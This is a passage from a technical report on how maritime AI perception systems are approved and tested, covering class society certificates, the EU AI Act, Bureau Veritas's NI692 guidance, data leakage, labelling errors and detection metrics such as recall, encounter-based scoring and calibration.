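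Approval in Principle is the earliest of these and the easiest to overrate. A supplier can use it to find out whether the society has a fundamental objection before spending more money. The guidelines on Overheid.nl describe a preliminary design as a high-level one covering the general arrangement, major systems and components. A society can judge such a design before anyone has trained the final detector.

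When DNV GL launched the guideline, its *Setting the standards for the future of shipping* offered suppliers of new technology an approval in principle. DNV's process can now lead to type approval, which needs much firmer evidence.

### Orca AI, AUTONOMAST and GAMA

Three recent announcements concern products that use AI or cameras to navigate. None of them includes a detection rate.

The strongest of the three covers perception itself. The Maritime Executive's *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026) is a press release by Orca AI, published on 6 April. ClassNK gave a Technology Qualification to the company's perception system as used in DFFAS+, a Japanese project of 51 companies to make fully autonomous shipping commercially practical. Three units with colour and thermal cameras give a 360-degree view around the ship, track objects and send the results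 to the autonomous navigation system.

The project's flagship, the *Genbu*, also has an automatic navigation notation from ClassNK and an autonomous vessel certificate from the Japanese transport ministry. Of the project's three documents, only the one for the perception technology is about Orca AI's product alone.

According to the release, the qualification confirms that the product meets "the performance requirements for autonomous navigation", but the release does not include those requirements. Orca AI's chief technology officer mentions work with ClassNK on perception accuracy, combining sensors and benchmarking, so tests very probably took place. However, the release contains no test results, such as detection range or recall, and does not include the number of encounters or the weather conditions. It is reasonable to conclude that ClassNK looked at evidence about perception and found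 it sufficient for this project, but people outside the project cannot tell whether the system would detect, for example, a kayak in low sun.

AUTONOMAST, a kit made by ST Engineering of Singapore, converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. Ozberk (2026) reported in November, in *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, that the company calls the kit's approval in principle the first under DNV's AROS rules. The assessment covered navigation and safety functions, including how operators and software work together, remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault handling. DNV found the design feasible and saw no significant technical barriers to building it. Ozberk warns that this is not blanket approval for every vessel and mission.

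The announcement, as he reports it, includes no test results. He recalls an earlier figure, published in 2024, of more than 10,000 hours of operation in the Singapore Straits. That is considerable experience, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it without knowing how many vessels the system encountered and how many it missed.

Another reason for caution is that ST Engineering has fitted the kit to vessels ranging from 15-metre boats to roll-on/roll-off ships. If the camera is 3 metres above the water on the small boat, the horizon is about 6 kilometres away, and a distant kayaker's head and shoulders may stand out near the skyline. If it is 25 metres above the water on the ship, the horizon is about 18 kilometres away, and the same kayaker appears from above, against the water. A detector trained mostly on one view may do worse on the other, and an approval of the general design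 does not show how well it works on either vessel.

Bureau Veritas granted approval in principle (AiP) to Greenroom Robotics' GAMA, software that combines data from several sensors, uses AI to navigate, and can be controlled from on board or ashore. Using its guideline NI641, the society made a "design-level assessment" within a defined scope and found GAMA's overall design principles in line with its rules for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The Maritime Executive's *Bureau Veritas Grants AiP to Greenroom Robotics' Maritime Autonomy Software* reproduces the society's own announcement, which does not describe the scope or give test results.

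Greenroom's chief operating officer accurately says that the approval validates the software's "design intent". He then refers to "proven and validated solutions", which a design-level assessment cannot support, because validation in IMO's sense concerns real operation. Greenroom may have evidence from real operation, but the Approval in Principle does not provide it.

Because test figures are not published, a shipowner who wants to rely on one of these documents should ask for the report behind it. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep test results private, so the lack of published figures does not mean that the products perform badly.

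### The EU AI Act and marine equipment

The EU's AI Act applies only indirectly to marine equipment, an arrangement kept by amendments adopted in July 2026, so it does not itself require disclosure of such figures. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to certain EU laws and to third-party assessment. These duties cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

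The Act divides the relevant product laws into two lists. For products in Section A, the duties on high-risk systems in principle apply directly. Section B contains the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU), which governs the approval of equipment on ships under EU flags. According to the consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that still apply to Section B products are the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a, and Articles 102 to 112. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, apply only once the Act's high-risk requirements have become part of the product law.

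Article 105 links the Act to ships by adding a paragraph to the Directive. Under that paragraph, the European Commission must "take into account" the Act's high-risk requirements when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment that contains AI safety components. The paragraph has applied since 27 July 2026. Manufacturers will therefore meet the requirements through a marine standard, if the Commission writes one. Article 105 sets no deadline, and taking a requirement into account is a weaker obligation than adopting it. The high-risk classification for products under both lists applies from 2 August 2028.

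A manufacturer also has to know whether its product is a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or user assistance is exempt. A supplier that sells a boat detector as a convenience for the officer might claim this exemption, but under the amended Act it does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier would have to argue that a missed boat endangers nobody because the officer keeps a full lookout anyway. That argument is hard to sustain for supervised autonomy, and experience with other automation suggests that officers may come to rely on decision support too.

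The division into lists has some odd effects. The directive on recreational craft is in Section A, so an AI safety component in a yacht could fall directly under duties that apply to a cargo ship only through a marine standard. The Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment that international conventions require flag states to approve. A camera system fitted in addition to the required radar may fall outside that directive, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not shipping. The camera system might therefore not count as high-risk unless another listed product law applied to it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a purely naval version of AUTONOMAST or GAMA would be exempt.

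### What DNV's engineers still find missing

Vogler and colleagues at DNV wrote in 2026 that early projects had relied on broad guidelines and a separate technology qualification for each case, which led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and a lot of engineering work. They expect the new AROS framework to reduce that work because later projects can reuse technology that has already gone through system qualification, but they do not present the framework as complete.

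They name three remaining needs: more detailed and quantitative performance metrics, more robust and standardised test methods for different operating contexts, and clearer competency standards for remote operators. DNV has already published a competence standard for these operators (DNV-ST-0324) and a recommended practice for certifying them (DNV-RP-0323), so the last need seems to be for greater clarity or wider agreement, while much more is missing on perception.

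A detector's score depends on what the test counts as a detection. Suppose one society counts a kayak as detected if the system marks it in any image during the approach, while another requires a steady track by the time the kayak is 70 metres away. The same detector might score 99% in the first test and 90% in the second. Both societies could issue a technology qualification, and a shipowner comparing the two certificates could not tell which test was harder.

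## What the guidance asks of data and training

A detector's score also depends on the pictures used to train and test it. Even under a strict definition of a detection, the score can be misleadingly high if the test pictures resemble the training pictures too closely or leave out the hard cases. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note usually known as NI692, covers the data, the model trained on it and the model's later use. It consists of recommendations, most of them worded with "should".

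### What NI692 covers

The note covers machine learning on ships and offshore units, with examples that include predicting engine faults, spotting corrosion and detecting vessels. According to *Recommendations for assessing machine learning systems in autonomous shipping* (2025), the Autonomous Ship Conference's summary of a talk by the society, the note follows ISO standards, the EU AI Act and a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The note does not cover language models, cybersecurity or software that follows rules written by people.

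NI692 also does not cover integrating a machine-learning system into a larger one, which limits its use for a ferry. An assessor can use it to judge whether a detector finds kayaks, but not to show that the ferry then stops in time. The closest it comes to this is a test of whether the system is compatible with the equipment around it.

Bureau Veritas divides the work between a provider, which develops the system, and a deployer, which adapts, operates and supervises it. One company can be both. The provider evaluates the model, and the deployer then validates the whole machine-learning system on real-world data. The note also uses "validation" as software developers often do, to mean comparing versions of a model during development and choosing the best. A supplier's "validation score" may therefore come from pictures used to choose the model, and it is not validation in IMO's sense.

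The file that goes to the society has 18 documents in six groups.

| Group | Documents | What the file for a boat detector would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Operational description | 4 | Intended waters, weather and light; known limits; who supervises the system |
| Risk management | 5 | Hazards with their causes and effects; safeguards; possible biases; effects on people |
| Data | 2 | Source, dates, size and known biases of each dataset; methods of cleaning, labelling and dividing the pictures |
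| Model development | 2 | Design, training history and weaknesses; test scores, with the criteria and the reasons for them |
| System development | 3 | Trials in real conditions; required computers and software; automatic safeguards |
| Operation | 2 | Plans for monitoring and maintenance, with logs and reports |

The provider and deployer run the tests and the society reviews their reports, so conflicts of interest matter. In one of the note's examples, a company that supplies data also helps evaluate the model and might select favourable data, so an independent team reviews the data's quality. The risk assessment has to cover every stage of the system's life, because a company that receives a dataset may not know what someone else did to it earlier. A supplier that decides against a safeguard should write down why.

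The note defines five degrees of automation and four degrees of human oversight, with a matrix showing which go together. At the fourth degree of automation, the system acts without approval but always informs the operator, much like DNV's supervised autonomy. Operators should be able to halt or override the system at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the loosest degree of oversight, where people have no control during operation and intervene only after an incident. A supplier of an uncrewed vessel would need to ask Bureau Veritas which of the two applies.

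The provider should also test robustness, meaning stable performance when the data or surroundings vary. The note's example report contains two such tests. One uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The other measures accuracy on pictures unlike the training data. The first is a demanding test against deliberate manipulation, but low sun and spray on the lens alter a picture in different ways, so a detector could pass that test and still fail in glare.

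Once the system is in use, automatic safeguards should respond when a sensor fails, the input data is poor, or someone operates the system outside its intended domain. Bureau Veritas wants the deployer to specify how the system detects each case, what it then does, and whom it notifies. The note also allows models to keep learning in service, provided a qualified person supervises them continuously.

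### Example figures, but no pass mark

NI692 sets no binding numerical threshold for a detector. It does contain many figures, all in worked examples:

| Measure | Example criterion | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of predictions that are correct) | at least 0.90 | 0.905 on test data |
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes, on average | at least 0.75 | 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy after deliberate changes to pixels | at least 0.85 | 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
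| Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input | at least 0.80 | 0.82, lowest 0.76 |
| Error rate during operation | at most 0.08 | 0.064 |

The supplier proposes and justifies its own criteria. Those used during operation should be as strict as possible and need Bureau Veritas's agreement. Bureau Veritas suggests that it might reject a maximum error rate of 0.3 as insufficient. That is the closest the note comes to setting a limit, and a detector with a much lower error rate could still be unfit to keep a lookout.

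Copying the example figures would be a mistake. A test accuracy of 0.905 means that 9.5% of predictions are wrong, which is above the 8% allowed in the example log. The two figures may measure different things, but the note does not define the error rate. Measuring an error rate at sea also requires knowing the right answers, and a kayak that nobody noticed would not be logged. Accuracy can also mislead. If nine pictures in ten show empty water, a detector that never reports anything has an accuracy of 0.90.

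Three of the example results pass because their average meets the criterion, although their lowest value is below it. If the lowest value came from pictures taken at night, the detector would pass even though it should not be used at night. An assessor should therefore ask what data the lowest value was measured on.

### How DNV and Lloyd's Register approach the subject

DNV covers the same subject in several recommended practices. DNV-RP-0665 is about machine-learning applications, DNV-RP-0510 about data-driven models and DNV-RP-0497 about data quality. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, RP-0665 refers to RP-0497 and to separate practices on sensor systems and digital twins (computer models of physical equipment), and RP-0671, on AI-enabled systems, refers to RP-0665. DNV presented nine new or updated practices together in October 2023, and its announcement describes their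 shared approach rather than the requirements of each.

| Point | Bureau Veritas | DNV |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One guidance note with a list of 18 documents | Several practices that refer to one another |
| Data quality | Ten aspects, such as completeness and relevance, within the note | Its own practice, RP-0497, which treats data as an asset in itself and as something ships and power grids need in order to operate |
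| Sensors | Checks on incoming data | Its own practice, RP-0317, with a process for assessing a specific sensor system |
| The larger system | Outside the note's scope | Central to the approach |
| Evidence | Reports on set topics | Claims, with evidence for each |
| Numerical thresholds | Examples only | None in the public descriptions |

DNV's arrangement suits a ferry better because it also covers the rest of the ship. NI692 is easier for a small supplier to work from because it lists every document to prepare and anyone can download it. The two could be combined by using the reports for Bureau Veritas as evidence for the detector's part of a DNV assurance case.

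Lloyd's Register and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, developed a framework for preparing training data. *Good practice in training set preparation for marine navigation systems* (Khatry and Thompson, 2021) sets it out, and *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) summarises it. The framework is research advice, not class rules. It addresses whether existing data suits the new task, whether it covers what the ship will meet, and whether the labels and images are accurate. For instance, a detector trained on Antarctic data may do badly in warm water because the vessels and the light are different. Adel and colleagues think the real measure of good practice is whether the trained model meets the system's requirements.

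An assessor reading the supplier's file needs to know what can be wrong with it. Three faults in the data are particularly damaging because the scores may look good despite them.

### Pictures from one voyage in both sets

Developers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. Data leakage occurs when information from the test part gets into the training part, which happens easily with video. The test then no longer shows how the model handles new data.

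A manufacturer films ten voyages at 15 pictures a second. On each voyage one kayak is in view for a minute, which gives 900 pictures per kayak and 9,000 in total. A program randomly assigns 80% of the pictures to the training set and the rest to the test set. For a typical test picture, the chance that both neighbouring pictures are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of test pictures have an almost identical neighbour in the training set, taken a fifteenth of a second earlier or later. The model can therefore do well on the test by memorising the ten kayaks and the shoreline behind them.

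Suppose the detector finds the kayak in 98% of pictures from encounters it has trained on, but in only 80% of pictures of kayaks that were not in its training data. The random split then gives a score of 98%. If the manufacturer instead trains a similar detector on eight voyages and tests it on the other two, the score should be about 80%. Two kayaks are far too few for a reliable figure, but this test does measure how well the detector finds kayaks it hasn't trained on. Adding a little clean data to the leaky test set barely corrects the score. If nine-tenths of the test pictures still come from familiar encounters, the score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2%.

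Bureau Veritas recommends that the training set "should not share instances with other datasets". If an instance is a single picture, the manufacturer in the example has complied, even though pictures from the same voyage can be in both sets. An assessor should insist that the data be divided by voyage, including for cross-validation, which NI692's example developer used to choose the final model. In cross-validation, the developer trains the model several times, each time leaving out a different portion of the data for testing. The results prove little if every portion contains pictures from every voyage. Developers also create extra pictures by mirroring or brightening existing ones. If they do this before dividing the data, a mirrored copy of a training picture can end up in the test set.

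An assessor cannot detect leakage from the scores alone. In the example report, accuracy is 0.92 on training data and 0.905 on test data. Such a small gap normally suggests that a model performs well on new pictures, but leakage produces a small gap too. The dataset descriptions in NI692 include the source and collection dates, but only for each dataset as a whole. The assessor needs the voyage, time and camera for every picture or, failing that, pictures from a new voyage to test on.

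### Wrong labels

A label is the answer that a person attaches to a picture, such as a box around a boat and the word "kayak". A model learns wrong answers if labels in the training set are wrong, and errors in the test set's labels distort its score, which can favour the supplier.

Suppose 1,000 test pictures each contain one kayak, but the labellers overlook 50 of them because of glare. The detector finds 910 of the 950 labelled kayaks, a score of 95.8%. If it also misses the 50 unlabelled ones, its true detection rate is 91%. The detector is quite likely to miss the same kayaks as the labellers, because both work from the same pixels. If it did find some of the 50, the test would wrongly count them as false alarms.

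Bureau Veritas recommends using labellers with suitable expertise and, as far as practicable, reviewing and cross-checking their work. Adel and colleagues suggest comparing labels with the known truth where it is available, or measuring how far labellers disagree. Comparing with the known truth is a much stronger check, since two labellers can agree on an image because both missed the same object. In a planned trial, kayaks will carry satellite positioning so that labels can be checked against their recorded positions.

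A labeller may know from AIS that a speck on the horizon is a tanker, even though nobody could tell from the picture. Adel and colleagues want labellers to flag such pictures. Training on them could teach the model to guess. But leaving them out of a test of the ship's lookout as a whole would be wrong, because the vessel was there and the lookout had to detect it.

### Conditions missing from the data

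NI692's examples contain this fault. One describes an autonomous navigation system for a ship that may operate by day and by night. The system's 50,000 labelled pictures come mostly from daylight, and the model is less accurate in low light. A second dataset, of AIS tracks, contains few smaller vessels. In an example maintenance report, the developers retrain the detector because operators want it to find small vessels better at night and in moderate fog. An assessor who had compared the earlier documents could have predicted the need for retraining, and should have refused approval for night use until tests at night supported it.

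Gaps are harder to see when they involve a combination of conditions. Suppose 2,000 of 50,000 pictures show kayaks, and 5,000 were taken in low sun. Both totals look adequate. If kayaks were as common in low sun as at other times, about 200 pictures would show both, but there might be only 10.

A German study, *VerifAI*, offers a way to find such gaps. In it, Koch, Stach and colleagues at Fraunhofer CML, a maritime research centre, set out how Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, could audit AI on ships. The study gives their view, not the agency's. They would have the manufacturer describe every picture by its weather, water, light and ship types, then work out how often each occurs. They also ask whether certain ship types are more or less frequent under certain conditions, which the two totals don't show.

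Distance also matters. The camera in the VerifAI example produces pictures 2,592 pixels wide. If its field of view is 60 degrees, an object one metre across fills about 35 pixels at 70 metres and 5 pixels at 500 metres. Adel and colleagues cite work in which software could sometimes locate objects of 5 pixels in satellite pictures, while identifying a face took about 32. Those are different tasks, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a detector might notice a kayak long before it can identify it, and that close-up pictures are poor evidence for either ability at long range.

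NI692 mentions repeating pictures from rare classes, but this adds no new examples. If a developer repeats 10 pictures of kayaks 20 times, the dataset gains files but still has only 10 different kayak pictures among those 200. Artificially altered pictures add some variety. Adel and colleagues want developers to check them as strictly as real ones, so that a rotated picture, for example, shows a view the ship could actually have.

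### Checking a detector from the outside

In the VerifAI audit, the auditor feeds pictures to the model and compares its outputs with the right answers, without looking at the model's design or weights. Koch and colleagues argue that this protects manufacturers' secrets and lets an authority use one procedure for many kinds of model. They exclude models that keep learning in service.

They illustrate the audit with an imaginary product, a camera that recognises ships and calculates their bearings:

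1. The manufacturer splits the product into parts that the auditor can test separately, here ship recognition and bearing calculation.
2. It defines the conditions in which each part should work. The ship recogniser is for daylight and clear visibility.
3. It proposes how to measure success and what result counts as a pass, and the auditor reviews the proposal.
4. It describes its training data in enough detail for the auditor to obtain similar pictures that the manufacturer has not used.
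5. The auditor runs the test across the whole range of permitted conditions, and also checks that the part stays inactive outside them.

In the example, the ship recogniser must find about 95% of ships and may report a ship in no more than 5% of cases where there is none. The results include 984 cases with a ship nearby, of which the product finds 980, or 99.6%. In the 266 cases without a ship, it raises one false alarm, or 0.4%. The product passes easily, but both it and the results are invented. Koch and colleagues recommend that authorities agree on international standards for such pass criteria.

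Fresh test data is the audit's main strength. A manufacturer gains nothing from mixing its voyages together if the auditor tests with pictures from another voyage. The auditor also has to avoid any public dataset that the manufacturer trained on.

Obtaining enough fresh pictures is expensive, so Koch and colleagues favour generating or altering them by computer, and they include samples from DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because they assume that a mixture of real and altered pictures makes a better test than real pictures alone, but the research they cite is about training models, not testing them. A generated picture of a kayak in low sun may look convincing to a person but fail to reproduce the sun's effect on a particular lens. Before relying on generated pictures, an auditor would have to show that detectors score similarly on them and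 on real ones.

The manufacturer also has considerable influence over how its own system is tested. It proposes the pass mark, and it sees sample test data beforehand so that it can point out differences from what it expected. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it also lets the manufacturer argue that the hardest pictures do not belong in the test. The auditor should record every picture removed and the reason.

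A closed-box test cannot show why a detector succeeds. A detector that responds to a boat's wake may pass on pictures of moving boats and then miss a drifting kayak. The file described in NI692 includes the model's known weaknesses and evidence on how it reaches its outputs. A surveyor could use it to find the doubtful conditions, then collect new pictures in those conditions and test the detector on them.

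### Korean Register and Singapore's plan for unmanned vessels

Korean Register and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) plan to write their own framework for verifying and validating perception and autonomy on unmanned surface vessels, including "AI-based perception algorithms". Korean Register's press release *DSTA and KR to Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Systems* (2026) announces their memorandum of understanding. DSTA will contribute systems engineering, and Korean Register its knowledge of policy, certification and safety standards. They hope the results will influence international standards for commercial as well as military vessels.

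DSTA has already had to do this work once without an agreed standard. In DSTA's *Making waves in maritime security*, one of its engineers explains that the agency and the navy devised their own framework for an unmanned patrol vessel, borrowing from other kinds of autonomous vehicle and testing extensively in simulation. That vessel's collision avoidance follows written rules, so it would fall outside NI692, and the new project has most to add in perception. The press release gives no timetable, test method or acceptance criterion, and Korean Register says the collaboration will support robust test methods.

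## Measuring whether a system sees what it must

Developers usually test a detector on labelled pictures and score it by comparing the boxes it draws with the labels. The standard scores come from general image-recognition research and count boxes one picture at a time. A lookout has to notice each boat early enough to avoid it, and a detector with good scores can still fail to do that.

### How developers score a detector

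A detector's box rarely coincides exactly with the labelled one, so the tester needs a rule for when the two match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

Suppose the label around a kayak is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 4 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 720 pixels and together cover 880, so the IoU is 720/880, or 0.82. If the kayak is farther away and its label is only 10 pixels by 5, the same 4-pixel error gives an IoU of 30/70, or 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, only the near kayak counts as found, although the detector drew a box around both.

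A box that matches a label is a true positive (TP). A box that matches no label is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a labelled object without a matching box is a false negative (FN), or miss. The distant kayak above therefore counts as a miss and a false alarm at once. Two ratios follow from these counts:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. If the pictures contain 50 boats and the detector draws 60 boxes, 45 of which match a boat, its precision is 45/60 = 0.75 and its recall is 45/50 = 0.90.

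Both ratios depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports an object. A lower threshold finds more boats but raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds, because it is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Suppose there are four boats, and the detector's four boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first boat, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth, which counts as 0, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69.

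Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes. Developers write mAP50 when the IoU threshold is 0.5. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a detector scores higher when its boxes fit the objects tightly.

### DNV's exercise with students

In the March 2025 competition, DNV gave 34 students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) 24 hours to build a detector for pictures of the view ahead of a Hurtigruten ship. DNV split the 464 labelled pictures into 70% for training, 20% for comparing versions and 10% for the final test, whose labels it kept secret. The competition was a learning exercise rather than an approval test, and half of each team's mark was for its report and presentation.

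The main performance metric was mAP50, partly because the competition website could rank teams on only one metric. But DNV told the students that recall mattered more than precision, because a detector has to find every potential obstacle to avoid collisions, even if it gets the class wrong. Precision becomes crucial once recall is high, because the two classes of sailing boat, under sail and under motor, follow different COLREG rules.

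mAP50 does not reflect this order of priorities. It treats each class separately, so a detector that finds a sailing boat but puts it in the wrong class gets a miss in one class and a false alarm in the other. It can also hide a loss of recall. When one team trained its model for 300 rounds instead of 100, mAP50 barely changed, from 0.433 to 0.435, while recall fell from 0.471 to 0.404. Anyone choosing by the main score would have picked the version that found fewer boats.

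The same team's best version reached a recall of 0.562 after the students enlarged the input pictures and changed several other settings. The lessons DNV lists include that larger pictures made distant boats easier to detect, that a small model can beat a large one when data is scarce, and that adding more altered copies of pictures does not necessarily help. Cutting pictures into very small windows produced more false alarms, because the model lost the context around each object. Some students also found that a network may rely on the background, so hiding it does not always improve the result. These low scores do not show how well commercial products perform, because DNV deliberately supplied very little data.

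DNV ran the exercise to understand perception better, because its work on testing autonomous navigation had until then concentrated on planning. DNV hopes to use the students' models in research on simulator tests.

### What 46 test pictures can support

A tenth of 464 pictures gives a test set of about 46. Suppose each picture contains one object and a detector finds 44 of the 46. Its measured recall is 95.7%, but another 46 pictures would probably give a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true recall, runs from about 85% to 99.5% under Clopper-Pearson, the standard exact method for counts. A surveyor could not tell from this test whether the ship's detector misses about one object in seven or one in 200.

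Results for a single class are even less certain. With ten classes, 46 objects average fewer than five per class. If the test contained five rescue vessels and the detector found all of them, the interval for rescue vessels would run from 48% to 100%.

The competition's rankings were also unstable. The website showed a public ranking based on 30% of the test data, or about 14 pictures, and later a final ranking based on the rest. One team rose from sixth in the public ranking to third in the final one, and another fell from third to fourth.

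Adel and colleagues insist that a measurement, including recall, is incomplete if reported without its uncertainty. The calculation of the interval above assumes 46 independent trials, so the interval is too narrow if the pictures are related. For example, ten pictures of the same fishing boat taken a second apart are closer to one trial than to ten.

### Two detectors with 90% recall

Suppose ten kayaks pass a ship, one after another, and a camera takes 100 pictures of each. Detector A misses each kayak in 10 of its 100 pictures, scattered through the approach. Detector B detects nine of the kayaks in all of their pictures but misses the tenth in all 100. Both detect a kayak in 900 of the 1,000 pictures, so both have a recall of 90%, and they could also have the same precision.

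Detector A may be adequate, because a tracker can carry a kayak's position across a gap of one or two pictures. With detector B, the ship may run into the tenth kayak. Neither recall per picture nor average precision can distinguish the two detectors, however many pictures the tester adds.

Two detectors with the same recall per picture can differ in safety, depending on whether their misses come singly or in runs. In a road example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. Suppose a detector has 90% recall per picture. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses an object in a particular run of 14 pictures is 0.1^14, or one in 100 trillion. If it instead sees nine objects in ten in every picture and never sees the tenth, the chance is one in ten.

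Real detectors fall between these extremes, but independence is a poor assumption. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a dark kayak in glare will still be dark and in glare a tenth of a second later. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in cars, therefore requires an explicit link between the error rate in single pictures and the rate of dangerous sequences, and this link may vary with the conditions. An assessor who receives only the recall per picture should ask for the link or test for dangerous sequences directly.

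### Scoring encounters instead of pictures

The direct way is to count encounters. Each meeting between the ship and an object it must detect is one trial, however many pictures it produces. Counted this way, detector A succeeds in ten out of ten encounters and detector B in nine.

Counting objects rather than pictures greatly reduces the amount of evidence a supplier can claim. Nine thousand pictures of ten kayaks count as ten trials, and even if the system detects all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 69% to 100%. A later calculation of how much testing is enough has to start from the number of objects.

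The tester also has to define success. Since the collision avoidance system works from tracks, the perception system should have a steady track of an object by the required range and keep it until the object is no longer a danger. *Requirements to object detection of autonomous navigation systems based on ship maneuverability* (2018), an Autosea project outline, makes the required range depend on the speed and manoeuvrability of both vessels. For the ferry and kayak in the earlier example, the range was 70 metres.

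The test also needs a definition of "steady". *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows a tester to ignore a miss in a single picture in the middle of a track, provided someone can show that the miss doesn't affect the driving task. It also warns that if the tester dates each detection to the moment the camera took the picture, the result leaves out computing time. The ferry and kayak approach each other at 4 metres per second, so if a detection takes 2 seconds to compute, they are 8 metres closer when it reaches the collision avoidance system. The test should use the time when that system receives the track.

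Testers should report results separately for each type of object and each condition. Suppose a system detects kayaks in time in 59 of 60 encounters in clear daylight, 19 of 20 at dusk and 12 of 20 in low sun. It succeeds in 90 of 100 encounters overall, but in only 60% of those in low sun, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The direction of approach can matter as much as the light. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) describes sea trials in which the radar had a blind sector of 65 degrees astern, where other vessels intermittently disappeared. The lidar was reliable only up to 50 metres and worked less well from there to 80, so it would be less reliable at the 70 metres required for the ferry.

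False alarms at sea should be measured per hour. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector draws one false box per thousand pictures, it draws 36 an hour. A tracker may filter out most of them, but an officer who gets even a few false warnings every hour may start to ignore them, and an uncrewed ferry may brake unnecessarily. Precision is a poor substitute for an hourly rate because it depends on how many boats the test pictures contain.

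The last thing to measure is position error, because a system can draw a box that closely matches the label and still put the boat at the wrong distance. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) simulated encounters between two ships and added random errors to the other ship's reported position, with 1,000 runs for each size of error. When the ships' courses crossed, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres without error to about 330 metres once the error's standard deviation (its typical size) reached 8 metres. In head-on meetings it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, and only with errors above 15 metres. The results show that the same error can matter more in one kind of encounter than in another, but the figures do not carry over to a real ship because the simulation used calm, open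 water and a simplified collision avoidance system.

Testers can measure position error by fitting the target boats with satellite positioning, as the researchers did in the sea trials with the radar and lidar. They should report the error by distance, because radar errors grow with range while AIS errors stay fairly constant (*NavEYE*, 2026). Public datasets are of limited help. Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar reviewed 38 of them for uncrewed vessels in *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) and found that they generally lack the data needed to align one sensor with another.

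Researchers on road vehicles have proposed metrics that account for how dangerous a missed object is. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes separate recall figures for objects in different classes of collision risk, starting with those that pose an imminent risk. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each miss by its effect on safety, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) produces a single value with five grades, from insufficient to excellent. Separate figures suit approval better, because good results elsewhere can offset a missed kayak in a combined score. Some road metrics also give more weight to nearby objects, as *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes. That could mislead at sea, where a fast boat on a collision course 300 metres away is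 more urgent than a moored one at 30 metres.

DNV is drafting a guideline for object detection and tracking systems, which might settle some of these choices. According to DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping*, the work is part of SAFEMATE, a research project with Kongsberg Maritime and other partners. The project used *Bastø VI*, a ferry on the Oslo fjord, to test a system that warns officers of uncharted obstacles. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* says the project produced new metrics for class services but does not list them.

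### Whether the stated confidence is right

A detector's confidence score looks like a probability, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it is one. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

P(detection is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

To check calibration, the tester groups detections by their confidence score. Suppose 200 detections have a confidence of about 0.9, but only 150 (75%) are real objects. Another 100 have a confidence of about 0.6, and 60 are real. The detector is overconfident by 0.15 in the first group and well calibrated in the second. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10.

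Errors in low confidence scores may be more dangerous than errors in high ones. If half the detections with a score of 0.2 are real boats, a system that ignores everything below 0.25 discards those boats. A score also doesn't mean the same thing in every product. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 detectors on pictures of ships, and the detectors' default thresholds for displaying a detection ranged from 0.25 to 0.60.

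Calibration should be checked separately in each condition, because a detector that is underconfident in clear weather and overconfident in glare can look well calibrated on average. Position estimates can be checked the same way. If a system gives 95% confidence that a kayak is within 5 metres of its reported position, the kayak's satellite recordings should place it within that distance about 95% of the time. But a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every kayak, if it reports only large ferries and its confidence matches how often it is right about them.

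### Benchmark results by weather, light and size

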